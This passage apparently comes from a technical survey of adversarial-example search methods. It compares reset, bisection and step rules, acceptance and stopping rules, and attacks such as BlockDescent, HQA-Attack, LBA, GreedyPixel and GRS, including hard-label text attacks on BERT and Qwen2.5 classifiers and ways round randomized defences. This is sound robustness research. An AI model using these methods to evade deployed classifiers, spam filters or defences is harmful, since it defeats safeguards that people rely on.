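From (3, 3), resetting the first coordinate gives (0, 3), which passes. Resetting the second gives (0, 0), which fails, so ten bisection steps bring the second coordinate down to about 1.002. The search ends after 12 queries near (0, 1), with a perturbation of length about 1. From there, neither coordinate can move closer to x on its own, except that the second could move another 0.002.

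Alternating steps of 0.1 between the two coordinates reduces them at the same rate. After 50 successful steps the search reaches (0.5, 0.5), and two failed steps then show that it can go no further. This point is the minimum, but finding it takes 52 queries instead of 12.

Small steps do better here because spreading a change over several coordinates reduces its L2 size, while a full reset concentrates the change in the coordinates that remain. The advantage depends on the norm. Both results have an L1 size of about 1, and the reset is better in L0 because it changes one coordinate instead of two.

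Small steps don't always help in L2 either. From (3, 1), reducing the coordinates in turn by 0.1 leads to (2, 0) after 20 queries. The second coordinate is then back at its original value, so only the first can still move, and the search ends at (1, 0), with length 1, after 31 queries. Full reset plus bisection reaches (0, 1), which has the same length, in 12 queries.

Equal steps preserve the difference between the coordinates until one of them reaches zero. Always moving the coordinate with the larger remaining change avoids this. From (3, 1), the first coordinate falls to 1, then both fall to 0.5, using 32 queries. This order makes sense for L2 because a step of s on a change of size d lowers the squared length by 2ds − s², which is greatest for the largest d. But it isn't always optimal. If the test were 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, the minimum would be at (0.4, 0.2), where the changes are unequal.

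Another option is to bisect the straight line from z to x, which moves all the coordinates at once. Bisection finds (0.5, 0.5) from (3, 3) in ten queries, but from (3, 1) it ends at (0.75, 0.25), with length 0.79. No coordinate can then move closer to x on its own.

Shrinking the step can reduce the number of queries. Suppose the search starts from (3, 3) with steps of 0.8, never moves past the original value, and halves the step after each pass in which every move fails. By the time steps of 0.1 fail, it has reached (0.4, 0.6), with length 0.72, in 16 queries. If the first step is 1 instead, the search goes through (1, 1) to (0, 1) and stays there, because the smaller steps that follow can't undo the move that took the first coordinate to zero.

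| Start | Rule | End | L2 size | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Full reset, then bisection | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 12 |
| (3, 3) | Steps of 0.1 in turn | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 52 |
| (3, 3) | Steps shrinking from 0.8 to 0.1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.72 | 16 |
| (3, 3) | Bisection of both together | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | Full reset, then bisection | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 12 |
| (3, 1) | Steps of 0.1 in turn | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 31 |
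| (3, 1) | Steps of 0.1, larger change first | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 32 |
| (3, 1) | Bisection of both together | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.79 | 10 |

### BlockDescent

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, use shrinking steps on whole blocks of pixels. RamBoAttack first follows gradients that it estimates from hard labels. When progress stalls, it switches to a block-coordinate search called BlockDescent, which can move away from points where the gradient method gets stuck. BlockDescent works as follows:

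1. Set the step δ to a chosen percentile of the absolute differences between the current image and x.
2. Copy the current image and pick m of its channel values at random, without replacement.
3. Around each one, take a square block that extends n pixels in every direction within the same colour channel.
4. Move every value in these blocks by δ toward its original value. Values that already equal the original stay where they are.
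5. Compute the L2 distance from the new image to x. If it isn't smaller than before, discard the image without a query.
6. Otherwise, query the classifier and keep the image if it is still adversarial.
7. When every value has been the centre of a block once, divide δ by a constant λ and start a new cycle.

The search leaves this loop when recent queries have brought too little progress. The step shrinks after every cycle, even if many moves succeeded.

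With m = 16, for example, a cycle over the 3,072 channel values of a CIFAR-10 image tries 192 new images and uses at most 192 queries. With n = 1, each block is three pixels wide, and a value away from the edges belongs to nine blocks, so it can move up to nine times in one cycle.

Vo and colleagues chose square blocks because convolutional networks apply small filters to local patches of an image. They hypothesise that changing a whole patch affects the filters' outputs more, so the search should need fewer queries.

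### Why the first step should not be too large

A BlockDescent step can overshoot the original value. A step of δ moves a value at distance d from its original to distance |d − δ|. If δ is between d and 2d, the value passes its original but ends up closer to it than before. If δ is greater than 2d, the value ends up farther away.

The same holds for a whole block on average. If k changed values each move once, the squared L2 distance changes by

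> kδ(δ − 2d̄),

where d̄ is the average distance of those values from their originals. The new image is closer to x only if δ is less than 2d̄.

For example, suppose five values differ from their originals by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.31, so δ must be below 0.62 to reduce the L2 distance. The median, 0.2, is a safe choice. It changes the differences to 0.15, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 and lowers the squared L2 distance from 0.85 to 0.43, although the first value moves farther from its original. A step of 0.7 would raise the squared distance to 1.13.

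Vo and colleagues set the first step by percentile so that it adapts to the size of the current differences. If the step δ is too large, most new images are farther from x, and several cycles may pass before the step is small enough. These images take computing time but no queries, because the algorithm checks distance before it queries the model. A step that is too small uses more queries, because with δ = 0.01, a value that differs by 0.8 needs 80 successful moves.

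Limiting each move to the smaller of δ and d would prevent overshooting. The published pseudocode has no such limit, so values rarely land exactly on their originals. This matters little for L2, which Vo and colleagues minimise, but it makes the method unsuitable for L0.

### Coordinates with only a few values

For a binary feature, the only possible move is a full reset. Bisection and small steps have nothing to add.

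A classifier may also treat continuous inputs as binary. Some of the networks that Schott and colleagues tested on handwritten digits first turn every pixel black or white, at a threshold of 0.5. The attack can then find the best step without querying the network. It resets a changed pixel if the pixel is still on the same side of the threshold as its original value, and otherwise moves it back to the threshold. For instance, a pixel that went from 0.1 to 0.9 can return to 0.5, which halves its change without altering the black-and-white image that the network classifies.

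Foolbox includes this as a separate step that refines the results of other attacks. Users can choose whether the threshold itself counts as black or white. The default is white, so a pixel that has to stay black must stop just below 0.5, where rounding can matter.

### Restoring words

Each position in a text can hold many different words, but they have no natural order, so there is no midpoint to test between the original word and its replacement. Hard-label text attacks therefore restore the original word where possible, and elsewhere look for a synonym closer in meaning to it.

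The usual measure of size is the perturbation rate, the percentage of words changed, which is L0 divided by the length of the text. Most attacks also estimate how similar the original and altered texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of them, which requires no queries to the classifier.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) presents an early attack of this type. It replaces random words, up to 30% of the text, with random synonyms until the label changes. It then tries restoring each word on its own and rules out any word whose restoration brings back the original label. It restores the remaining words one after another, starting with the one whose restoration alone makes the text most similar to the original, and stops when a restoration brings back the original label. Words later in the order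 may therefore stay changed even if the attack could have restored them.

A genetic algorithm then refines the result. At a chosen position, it first tries restoring the original word. If that removes the error, it tests synonyms and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while preserving the error. It also combines pairs of candidate texts by choosing each word at random from one of the two. The final changes can be very small. Maheshwary and colleagues made BERT, a language model, change its label for "Highly watchable stuff" from positive to negative by replacing "Highly" with "Exceedingly".

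*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improves the restoring stage by recalculating the order after every successful restoration, since each restoration changes the similarity of the whole text. The attack also continues past failures and stops only when no single word can be restored, so the result of this stage is 1-minimal. For n changed words, the stage takes between about n and n(n + 1)/2 queries.

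For each word that remains changed, HQA-Attack then looks for a better synonym without testing all 50 candidates:

1. It tests five random synonyms and picks the one that is still adversarial and makes the text most similar to the original. This is the "transition word".
2. It takes five synonyms of the transition word and computes how each would affect similarity, without any queries.
3. From these results, it estimates a direction in the space of word vectors that should increase similarity.
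4. It chooses the synonym that lies most nearly in this direction from the transition word and keeps the text adversarial.

The attack then starts again from the original text and inserts the new words one by one until the label changes. Some positions may no longer need a change, so this stage can lower the perturbation rate as well as improve the synonyms.

### How much each stage contributes

Both groups tested their attacks with one stage removed. The table gives average perturbation rates in percent. IMDB and Yelp contain long reviews, MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and WordCNN is a small convolutional text classifier.

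| Attack and classifier | Dataset | Random start | Without synonym search | Without restoring stage | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, BERT | IMDB | 20.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Genetic, BERT | Yelp | 24.3 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| HQA-Attack, WordCNN | IMDB | 31.0 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| HQA-Attack, WordCNN | Yelp | 38.6 | 7.9 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| HQA-Attack, WordCNN | MR | 39.2 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 11.2 |

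Restoring words accounts for most of the reduction. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so in the first row restoring alone cuts the number of changed words from about 43 to 13, and both stages together cut it to 7. The genetic attack does well without its restoring stage because the genetic algorithm also tries the original words, but Maheshwary and colleagues report that it runs at least five times slower without that stage.

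Liu and colleagues found that, with a limit of 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack changed fewer words than the genetic attack on all five of their classification datasets. Against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of words on IMDB, compared with 5.6% for the genetic attack, and 11.0% on AG News, compared with 17.8%. In its own paper, the genetic attack changed 3.1% of words on IMDB, but the limit there was 100 rounds of the algorithm rather than a number of queries.

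### Newer text attacks

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that greedy attacks fix one position after another and never revisit them. Their method repeatedly picks any position where the starting text differed from the original, even one it has since restored, and proposes a random synonym. Before querying the classifier, it scores the new text on similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have caused errors before, and low-scoring proposals are less likely to be tried. When a proposal succeeds, the attack restores as many original words as it can.

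LBA has its largest advantage when queries are scarce. These are the perturbation rates that Guo and colleagues measured against BERT:

| Dataset | Query limit | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| MR | 150 | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| IMDB | 400 | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 10.1% | 3.7% |

The last row is best read with some caution, because Liu and colleagues reported 3.6% for HQA-Attack on IMDB, also against BERT and with 1,000 queries. Guo and colleagues count the queries used to find the starting text and may have used a different trained version of BERT, but it is unclear whether these differences explain such a large gap. LBA may therefore have little or no advantage at 1,000 queries.

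A low perturbation rate does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label texts that LBA had altered. Their labels matched the original labels for 90.6% of the IMDB texts but only 70.4% of the short MR sentences, where one wrong synonym can reverse the sentiment.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, question whether an attack should start from a heavily altered text, because bringing it back towards the original uses so many queries. PivotAttack starts from the original, looks for a small group of words that keep the label stable when other words change, and then replaces the words in that group. With 100 queries against BERT on Yelp, it succeeded on 9.7% of texts and changed 1.0% of their words. HyGloadAttack, which starts from an altered text, had the same success rate but changed 2.1%. Liang and colleagues did not compare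 PivotAttack with HQA-Attack or LBA.

The two approaches can also work together. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs HQA-Attack first, then up to two other attacks on the texts where it fails. It allows a total of 1,000 queries and changes at most 10% of the words. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for the task, this raised the success rate on short film reviews from 37.5% to 42.0%, while the average perturbation rate barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.8%.

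Comparing perturbation rates between attacks with different success rates can be misleading, because each average covers only the texts where that attack succeeds. When Chen and colleagues switched to random search to choose the sequence of attacks, the perturbation rate on a set of Yahoo questions fell from 4.4% to 3.3%. But the success rate also fell, from 56.5% to 28.1%, and the texts where the attack still succeeded were probably the easier ones. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every attack the same starting texts, so they all succeed on the same set.

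## Rules for accepting a move

Once the search has picked coordinates and a step, it either moves to the resulting candidate or stays at the current point. The strict rule accepts a candidate only if it is still adversarial and is closer to the original input x than the current point is. Some alternatives have stronger requirements, and others allow moves that the strict rule would reject.

### The strict rule

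The strict rule keeps every accepted point adversarial and never lets the distance rise, so the search only has to store its current point. The search also can't cycle, since returning to an earlier point would raise the distance.

Checking the distance before each query, as the BlockDescent search of Vo and colleagues does, saves queries when steps can overshoot the original values. It saves none if the search uses only resets, because every reset brings the input closer to x. Suppose five values differ from their originals by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the search tries moving each one 0.3 toward its original. The first two would overshoot and end up farther away than before, at 0.25 and 0.2, so only the other three candidates need a query. At that rate, 1,000 queries cover about 1,667 candidates.

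The rule needs an adjustment for L-infinity. If two pixels share the largest change, as in (0.4, 0.4), shrinking either one alone leaves L-infinity at 0.4, so the strict rule rejects every single-pixel move. The search can also accept a move that leaves L-infinity unchanged if it lowers L1. L-infinity still never rises, and the search never returns to an earlier image.

### When success is a matter of degree

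A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attack on it needs a rule for how many labels must change. In SegPAR, Song and colleagues define a success ratio, the share of pixels whose predicted label differs from the network's prediction for the clean image. An image counts as adversarial if this ratio is at least a threshold τ. Their version of the Pointwise attack removes a change only if the ratio stays at or above τ.

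The threshold τ affects both the damage and the size of the perturbation. If τ is 0.5 and the starting noise changes 62% of the labels, resets can lower that share by up to 12 percentage points. A higher τ allows a smaller drop. Song and colleagues tried several thresholds for Pointwise and SparseEvo and reported the run that came closest to changing 5% of the pixels. Pointwise sometimes stayed far above this target. On street scenes, against a network trained to resist attacks, it changed 25.6% of the pixels after nearly 1,000 queries, compared with 9.6% for SparseEvo.

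A ratio can also measure partial progress, but each label must be compared with the original prediction. Some earlier attacks that add pixels step by step counted every label that changed since the previous step. This rewards changes that return a pixel to its correct label or switch it from one wrong label to another. SegPAR instead gives +1 for each new error, −1 for each corrected error and 0 for a switch between wrong labels.

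Song and colleagues tested this reward in Sparse-RS, an attack that swaps pixels at random. They measured the damage by the mean overlap between the network's predicted regions and the true ones, which runs from 0 to 1. On one set of photographs, the attack left an overlap of 0.536 with the old reward and 0.304 with the new one, with the same number of pixels changed each time. But on street scenes, one attack left a higher overlap with the new reward, 0.210 instead of 0.176, although it also changed fewer pixels.

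### Requiring a margin

A point that barely passes the adversarial test may fail after rounding or on another machine. A search with access to scores can guard against this by requiring the wrong class to lead by some margin κ. Carlini and Wagner build such a margin into their loss for a target class t:

> ℓ(z) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

The loss stops falling once t's score leads the next highest by κ, so with κ = 0, t only needs the highest score. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 when they want the smallest perturbation and raise it when they want examples that also fool other networks.

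Requiring a margin does not always increase the number of changed coordinates (L0). In the example with contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 5, resetting the smallest first leaves the 4 and the 3, which total 7. The search would end with the same two changes if it required a margin of 1 or 2, meaning a total of 6 or 7. A margin of 3 or more would force it to keep another change.

In L2, the length of the smallest perturbation that passes the test increases continuously as the test becomes stricter. For example, if the test is z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 and x is the origin, that length is 0.71. Requiring a sum of at least 1.1 raises it to 0.78.

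Hard labels don't include the margin, but the search can test a second point slightly closer to x than the candidate and accept the candidate only if both points are adversarial. This takes an extra query for every candidate that is adversarial, so it makes most sense near the end of the search.

### Requiring a minimum decrease

A search can also require each move to reduce the distance by at least some amount η. Like the ordinary distance check, checking this requires no query. The requirement also limits the number of accepted moves, so a search that starts at a distance of 3 with η = 0.01 can accept at most 300.

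Requiring a minimum gain η can make the search reject many small resets that together would lower the distance substantially. Resetting a change of size d when the L2 distance is D lowers the distance by about d²/(2D). If D = 2 and d = 0.05, the gain is about 0.0006, so a search with η = 0.001 would reject the reset. But resetting 400 such changes would lower the distance from 2 to 1.73. Resetting them in groups of ten avoids the problem, because each group lowers the distance by about 0.006.

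For L0, every successful reset lowers the number of changed coordinates by at least one, so requiring a minimum decrease of one has no effect. A higher minimum would rule out resetting a single coordinate.

### Trading loss against distance

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, replace the two conditions with a single objective. They consider an attacker who wants to get a malicious input, such as a spam message, past a filter. The filter computes a score f(z), which is positive for inputs it considers malicious and negative for those it considers harmless. Their method, CoordinateGreedy, tries to minimise

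> Q(z) = f(z) + c(z, x),

where c is the cost of changing x into z. The method works as follows:

1. Start from the original input x.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. If the feature is discrete, try all its values and choose the one that lowers Q the most. If it is continuous, move it by −τ times the derivative of Q with respect to that feature, where τ is the step size.
4. Repeat until Q has almost stopped changing.
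5. If f(z) is still zero or more, return x. Otherwise, return z.

Unlike a reset search, CoordinateGreedy starts at x and moves away from it, and the cost limits how far it moves. It finds the minimum of Q if f is convex and the features are continuous. Otherwise, it uses random restarts to avoid poor results.

A weight λ in the cost controls how large the changes become. Li and colleagues mainly use an exponential cost, but a simpler one shows the effect. Suppose there is only one feature, with x = 0, f(z) = 1 − z and a cost of λz². Any z above 1 evades the filter, and Q is lowest at z = 1/(2λ).

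| λ | z that minimises Q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | Does not evade, so the method returns x |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | Evades with a change 25% larger than necessary |
| 0.1 | 5 | Evades with a change five times as large as necessary |

Li and colleagues show the same effect in images of handwritten digits. As λ falls, the changes grow, until the images that evade neural networks look entirely unlike the originals.

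The changes can be larger than necessary because f keeps falling after the input has evaded the filter, so further changes can still improve Q. Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0 avoids this because it stays at zero once the attack succeeds. They weight the loss instead of the distance, so a large c in their objective has the same effect as a small λ.

On MNIST digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

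A single weight on the loss may not suit the whole search. For a loss based on class probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end. Losses based on the raw scores don't have this problem, and the best loss they tried gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst.

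A penalised search can pass through points that aren't adversarial, which the strict rule forbids, but this helps little without the model's scores. With hard labels, the loss is either 0 or 1. If the penalty weight c is larger than the starting distance, every non-adversarial point has a higher objective than the starting example, so the penalised rule is the same as the strict one.

### Accepting worse points

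Simulated annealing accepts a candidate that increases the distance by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. In a reset search, such a move usually restores a change that the search had reset. The candidate must still be adversarial.

In the five-change example, a strict search can get stuck with the changes worth 3, 1 and 1. Restoring the change worth 4 would raise L0 from 3 to 4, which the strict rule never allows. Annealing accepts this move with probability 0.37 at T = 1 and 0.14 at T = 0.5. Four resets are then possible. Resetting the change worth 4 leads back to the stuck point, but any of the other three leads to a result with two changes, the minimum.

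Most annealing moves that restore a reset change are less useful in a real image. If the search has reset 480 of 500 changes and restoring only a few of them would help, annealing will mostly restore useless changes, and it needs at least one query to remove each of them again. Because annealing can increase the distance, the search must also store the best point it has found.

### GreedyPixel

A search that can see the model's scores can accept moves according to how they change the loss. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to build up a perturbation from the clean image. Its loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative loss means the attack has succeeded.

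At each pixel, GreedyPixel tries changing each colour channel by +ε or −ε. Three channels give 2³ = 8 combinations, and each takes one query. The attack keeps the best combination if it lowers the loss, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. It orders the pixels by their gradients on a substitute network, because the target's gradients are unavailable. If the substitute is misleading, the attack wastes queries but never accepts a change that raises the loss.

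One pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 photograph. Wang and colleagues tested the attack with a limit of 20,000 queries and ε = 4/255. It fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on every image, using 1,997 queries on average, but fooled a ResNet-50 network on only 60.0% of ImageNet photographs.

With no limit on ε, GreedyPixel succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images with an average of 318 queries. BruSLe, an attack that changes a fixed number of pixels, succeeded on 98.7% with 367 queries. But BruSLe could change only ten pixels, while GreedyPixel can visit about 40 in 318 queries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack needs fewer changes.

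We can only be certain that no change to a single pixel will lower the loss further after a full pass that accepts no changes. Wang and colleagues argue that one full pass is enough, but changing a later pixel can change which combination is best for an earlier one.

GreedyPixel also never tries a pixel's original value again, so it can't undo a change that has become unnecessary. Its result is therefore a good starting point for a reset search.

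### Proposing by gradient and accepting by loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces GRS, an attack that uses gradients to suggest moves but not to judge them. GRS changes exactly k pixels and tries to make the network fail by swapping some of them for others:

1. Change k random pixels to random values.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each unchanged pixel would help and how much each changed pixel contributes. The second estimate is the gradient times the change, the same product that Carlini and Wagner use in their L0 attack.
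3. Draw q pixels to add and q to drop at random, favouring those with better estimates.
4. Set each added pixel to the extreme value that the sign of the gradient favours.
5. Run the network and keep the swap only if the correct class's lead over the others shrinks.

The number q starts at 80% of k and falls during the search. After a failed swap, GRS avoids the pixels it has just tried until it accepts another swap or runs out of pixels to try.

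The gradient predicts the effect of a move poorly. In measurements made during the search, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet networks. Changing a pixel completely is too large a step for a linear estimate to be accurate.

The gradient ranked pixels to remove more accurately than pixels to add. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, its rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. GRS therefore follows the ranking closely when it removes pixels and loosely when it adds them. The higher correlation for removals also supports using gradients to order resets, provided that the search still tests each reset.

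The main comparison was with sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS did better than sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it. GRS was significantly stronger in eight settings, and it needed less than half the maximum computation of sparse-AutoAttack.

Most of this strength depends on the acceptance rule. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 network, the share rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. Accepting every swap corresponds to annealing at an infinite temperature, so we can infer little from this result about accepting occasional worse moves at a low temperature.

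Being able to drop pixels probably matters too. With ten pixels on a standard CIFAR-10 network, GRS failed on 0.1% of images and GreedyPixel on 36.8%. However, GRS needs gradients and works with a fixed number of pixels, k. To find the smallest number that works, a user would have to rerun it with smaller values of k.

### Random classifiers and false acceptances

All these rules assume that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Some defences break this assumption by adding random noise to the input or switching off random parts of the network. The adversarial test then passes with some probability, and the user has to choose how high that probability must be, for example 0.9.

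Suppose resetting a pixel leaves an image that passes the test only 30% of the time. A single test usually rejects the reset, but a search that goes over the pixels repeatedly will try it again. After ten tries, the probability that the search has accepted it at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

A false rejection does little harm, because the next pass can try the reset again. A false acceptance is permanent under the strict rule, because undoing the reset would increase the distance. Later resets may then be falsely accepted too, and the search can return all the way to x while the reported perturbation keeps shrinking.

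*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured how noise affects HopSkipJump, a hard-label attack that estimates gradients and uses binary search to find the decision boundary. It replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones and compared three versions on MNIST. The table gives the median perturbation size.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | With a majority vote of three | PopSkipJump |
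|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

One wrong answer can send a binary search into the wrong half of the interval, so even 5% noise more than tripled the perturbation. Voting helped, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gave worse results at 10% noise. The bisection phase of a coordinate search is vulnerable to wrong answers in the same way.

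PopSkipJump instead estimates the noise level and the position of the boundary together, and chooses each query to learn as much as possible about them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that some points need more queries than others, so repeating every query the same number of times wastes queries.

A reset search can apply the same idea with a sequential test, which stops once the answer is clear. To distinguish a pass probability of 0.9 from one of 0.3, the test keeps a total that starts at zero. It adds ln(0.9/0.3), about 1.10, for each pass and subtracts ln(0.7/0.1), about 1.95, for each failure. It accepts the candidate if the total reaches 4.6 and rejects it if the total falls to −4.6.

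Five passes in a row are enough to accept a candidate, and three failures in a row are enough to reject it. The probability of accepting a candidate that passes 30% of the time is at most about 1%, and rejecting it takes about five queries on average. The probability that at least one of ten separate tests accepts it is up to 10%, so a search that retries rejected resets should use a stricter threshold.

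A majority vote of three is much weaker. It accepts the same candidate 22% of the time, so the probability that at least one of ten such votes accepts it is 0.91.

### Rounding to 8-bit values

Standard image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many attacks work with fractions between 0 and 1. Saving the image rounds these fractions, which may move the image back across the decision boundary.

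*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes a test of 20 tools that search for adversarial examples. After rounding, some of the examples from 14 of the tools were no longer adversarial. Success rates fell from 100% to 28% for the Boundary Attack and from 100% to 10% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

Ending at the boundary was a major reason rounding destroyed adversarial examples. BIM, a gradient attack, lost no examples to rounding when it moved in steps of whole grey levels. Foolbox's version adds a binary search toward the original image by default, and with that search, rounding destroyed 90% of the examples. Bisection in a coordinate search carries the same risk.

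Full resets are safe if the original image and the starting example both have whole-number values. Partial steps can produce fractional values. The simplest solution is to bisect over the 256 grey levels, so that the search tests only values that can be saved.

If the search has produced fractional pixel values, it can round each one away from the pixel's original value instead of to the nearest whole number. This increases each change by less than one grey level, and the image remains adversarial if larger changes in the same directions never undo the misclassification.

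Carlini and Wagner round to the nearest value and, if this makes the attack fail, repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time. They report that the repair never failed. The 10% success rate above came from their code without this repair. In a separate test on MNIST, *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* found that the repair saved many more examples without making the perturbations larger. But the repair uses gradients, so it is hard to add to a black-box attack.

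A larger confidence margin can also help examples survive rounding, but less reliably. It increased the number that survived for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but not for ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces values outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. It can only be needed when a step moves a coordinate past its original value, because every value between the current and original values is valid. For example, if a pixel has an original value of 0.02 and a current value of 0.1, a step of 0.15 toward the original takes it to −0.05, which clipping changes to 0.

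The search should clip the candidate before measuring its distance and querying the classifier, and then store the clipped version. Otherwise, the distance and the label may belong to different images.

Clipping only inside the loss causes a different problem for gradient methods. Once a value is far outside the range, small changes to it have no effect on the clipped image, so its gradient is zero and the search can get stuck. In tests by Carlini and Wagner with their best loss and random target classes, clipping inside the loss gave an average L2 distance of 4.11, compared with 3.41 for clipping the image itself after each step.

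### Different machines and batch sizes

The same image can receive slightly different scores on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that neural network software often runs a quick speed test to choose the fastest routine for the hardware and input shape, and that different routines can add numbers in different orders. The input shape includes the batch size, so an image that passed as one of 32 candidates in a batch may get slightly different scores on its own.

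*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that such differences are harmless when the leading class is far ahead but become visible when they change which class leads. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) uses this effect to identify a service's hardware, by adjusting inputs until they lie on the boundary between classes and receive different labels on different hardware. A coordinate search can produce similar inputs by accident.

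Repeating the query on the same machine may not reveal the problem. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a language model gave identical internal values in ten repeated runs on each of seven types of GPU, at all three batch sizes tested. But the values differed between GPU generations.

Rounding to 8 bits is probably a greater risk than numerical differences for most image attacks, because it can change a pixel value by up to half a grey level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic are far smaller. Numerical differences matter more for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, where a single operation can have a relative error of about 0.0005.

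### The final check

Passing the test during the search does not guarantee that the saved file is adversarial. GRS runs the network again after each success, which can catch mistakes in the search but not errors from saving the image or changing machines. A fuller check has four steps:

1. Save the image in its final format, without lossy compression, and load it again.
2. Measure its distance from the original using the loaded values.
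3. Classify it with the software, hardware and batch size that the attack is meant to work on. If the classifier is random, repeat the test with new queries.
4. If the image fails, go back to the previous accepted point and check that one.

The last step requires the search to keep its most recent accepted points. Each is slightly farther from x than the one accepted after it, and those from before the bisection phase are likely to have more slack. The reported distance should be that of the closest point that passes the whole check.

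## Rules for stopping

Under the strict acceptance rule, a search can stop at any time and still return a valid upper bound on the minimum distance. The stopping rule determines how many queries the search uses and what else the user can conclude about the final point. Some rules guarantee that no single further reset would leave the point adversarial, while others show only that the search ran out of queries.

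### A full pass without an accepted move

If the search tries to reset every changed coordinate and every attempt fails, the final support is 1-minimal. The search can stop as soon as every remaining coordinate has failed since the last accepted move, even partway through a pass, because the input hasn't changed since that move.

The guarantee covers only the moves that the search tested. After a failed pass over groups of ten coordinates, resetting single coordinates might still work, as might steps of 0.05 after a failed pass with steps of 0.1. BlockDescent discards candidates that lie farther from x without querying them, so a cycle with too large a step may accept no moves because it queried almost none of its candidates.

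To show that no pixel of an 8-bit image can move closer to its original value, the search has to test every grey level between each changed pixel's current value and its original, including the original. The number of queries equals the L1 size of the perturbation in grey levels. For 20 pixels that each differ by 100 levels, that is 2,000 queries, compared with 20 for testing full resets alone. Even if all these single-pixel changes fail, moving two pixels together might still give a smaller adversarial perturbation.

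### Why one failed coordinate proves nothing

Suppose 20 of 500 changes are essential and the search can reset all the others. If it tries the changes in random order, it makes about 23 successful resets on average before the first failure. A search that stopped there would leave about 477 changes, although 20 are enough.

A longer run of failures is better evidence that none of the remaining changes can be reset, but only trying all of them makes it certain. If 300 changes remain and only two of them can still be reset, the first 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.44.

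How the search draws its coordinates matters too. With 784 pixels, a shuffled pass tries each of them in exactly 784 draws. If the search instead draws a pixel at random each time and may draw the same one again, 784 draws miss about 288 pixels on average. When k pixels are still untried, the next new one takes 784/k draws on average, so the expected total is

> 784 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/784) ≈ 5,700.

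When a search draws pixels uniformly with replacement from a 784-pixel image, it takes 784 draws on average to find the last untried pixel. The search needs about 8,800 draws in total to be 99% sure of having tried every pixel. It should therefore finish with one pass through all the pixels in shuffled order.

### A step below the tolerance

Some searches stop when their step size falls below a set value. If the step shrinks only after a pass in which every move fails, stopping means that no single coordinate could move by the last step size tested. A fixed schedule gives a much weaker guarantee, because the step can shrink while moves of the current size would still succeed.

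Suppose each coordinate can move once per pass, and the step starts at 0.1 and halves after every pass. A coordinate can then travel at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so a pixel that starts 0.8 from its original value is still at least 0.6 away when the step becomes negligible. BlockDescent also shrinks its step after every cycle, but its overlapping blocks let a value move several times per cycle.

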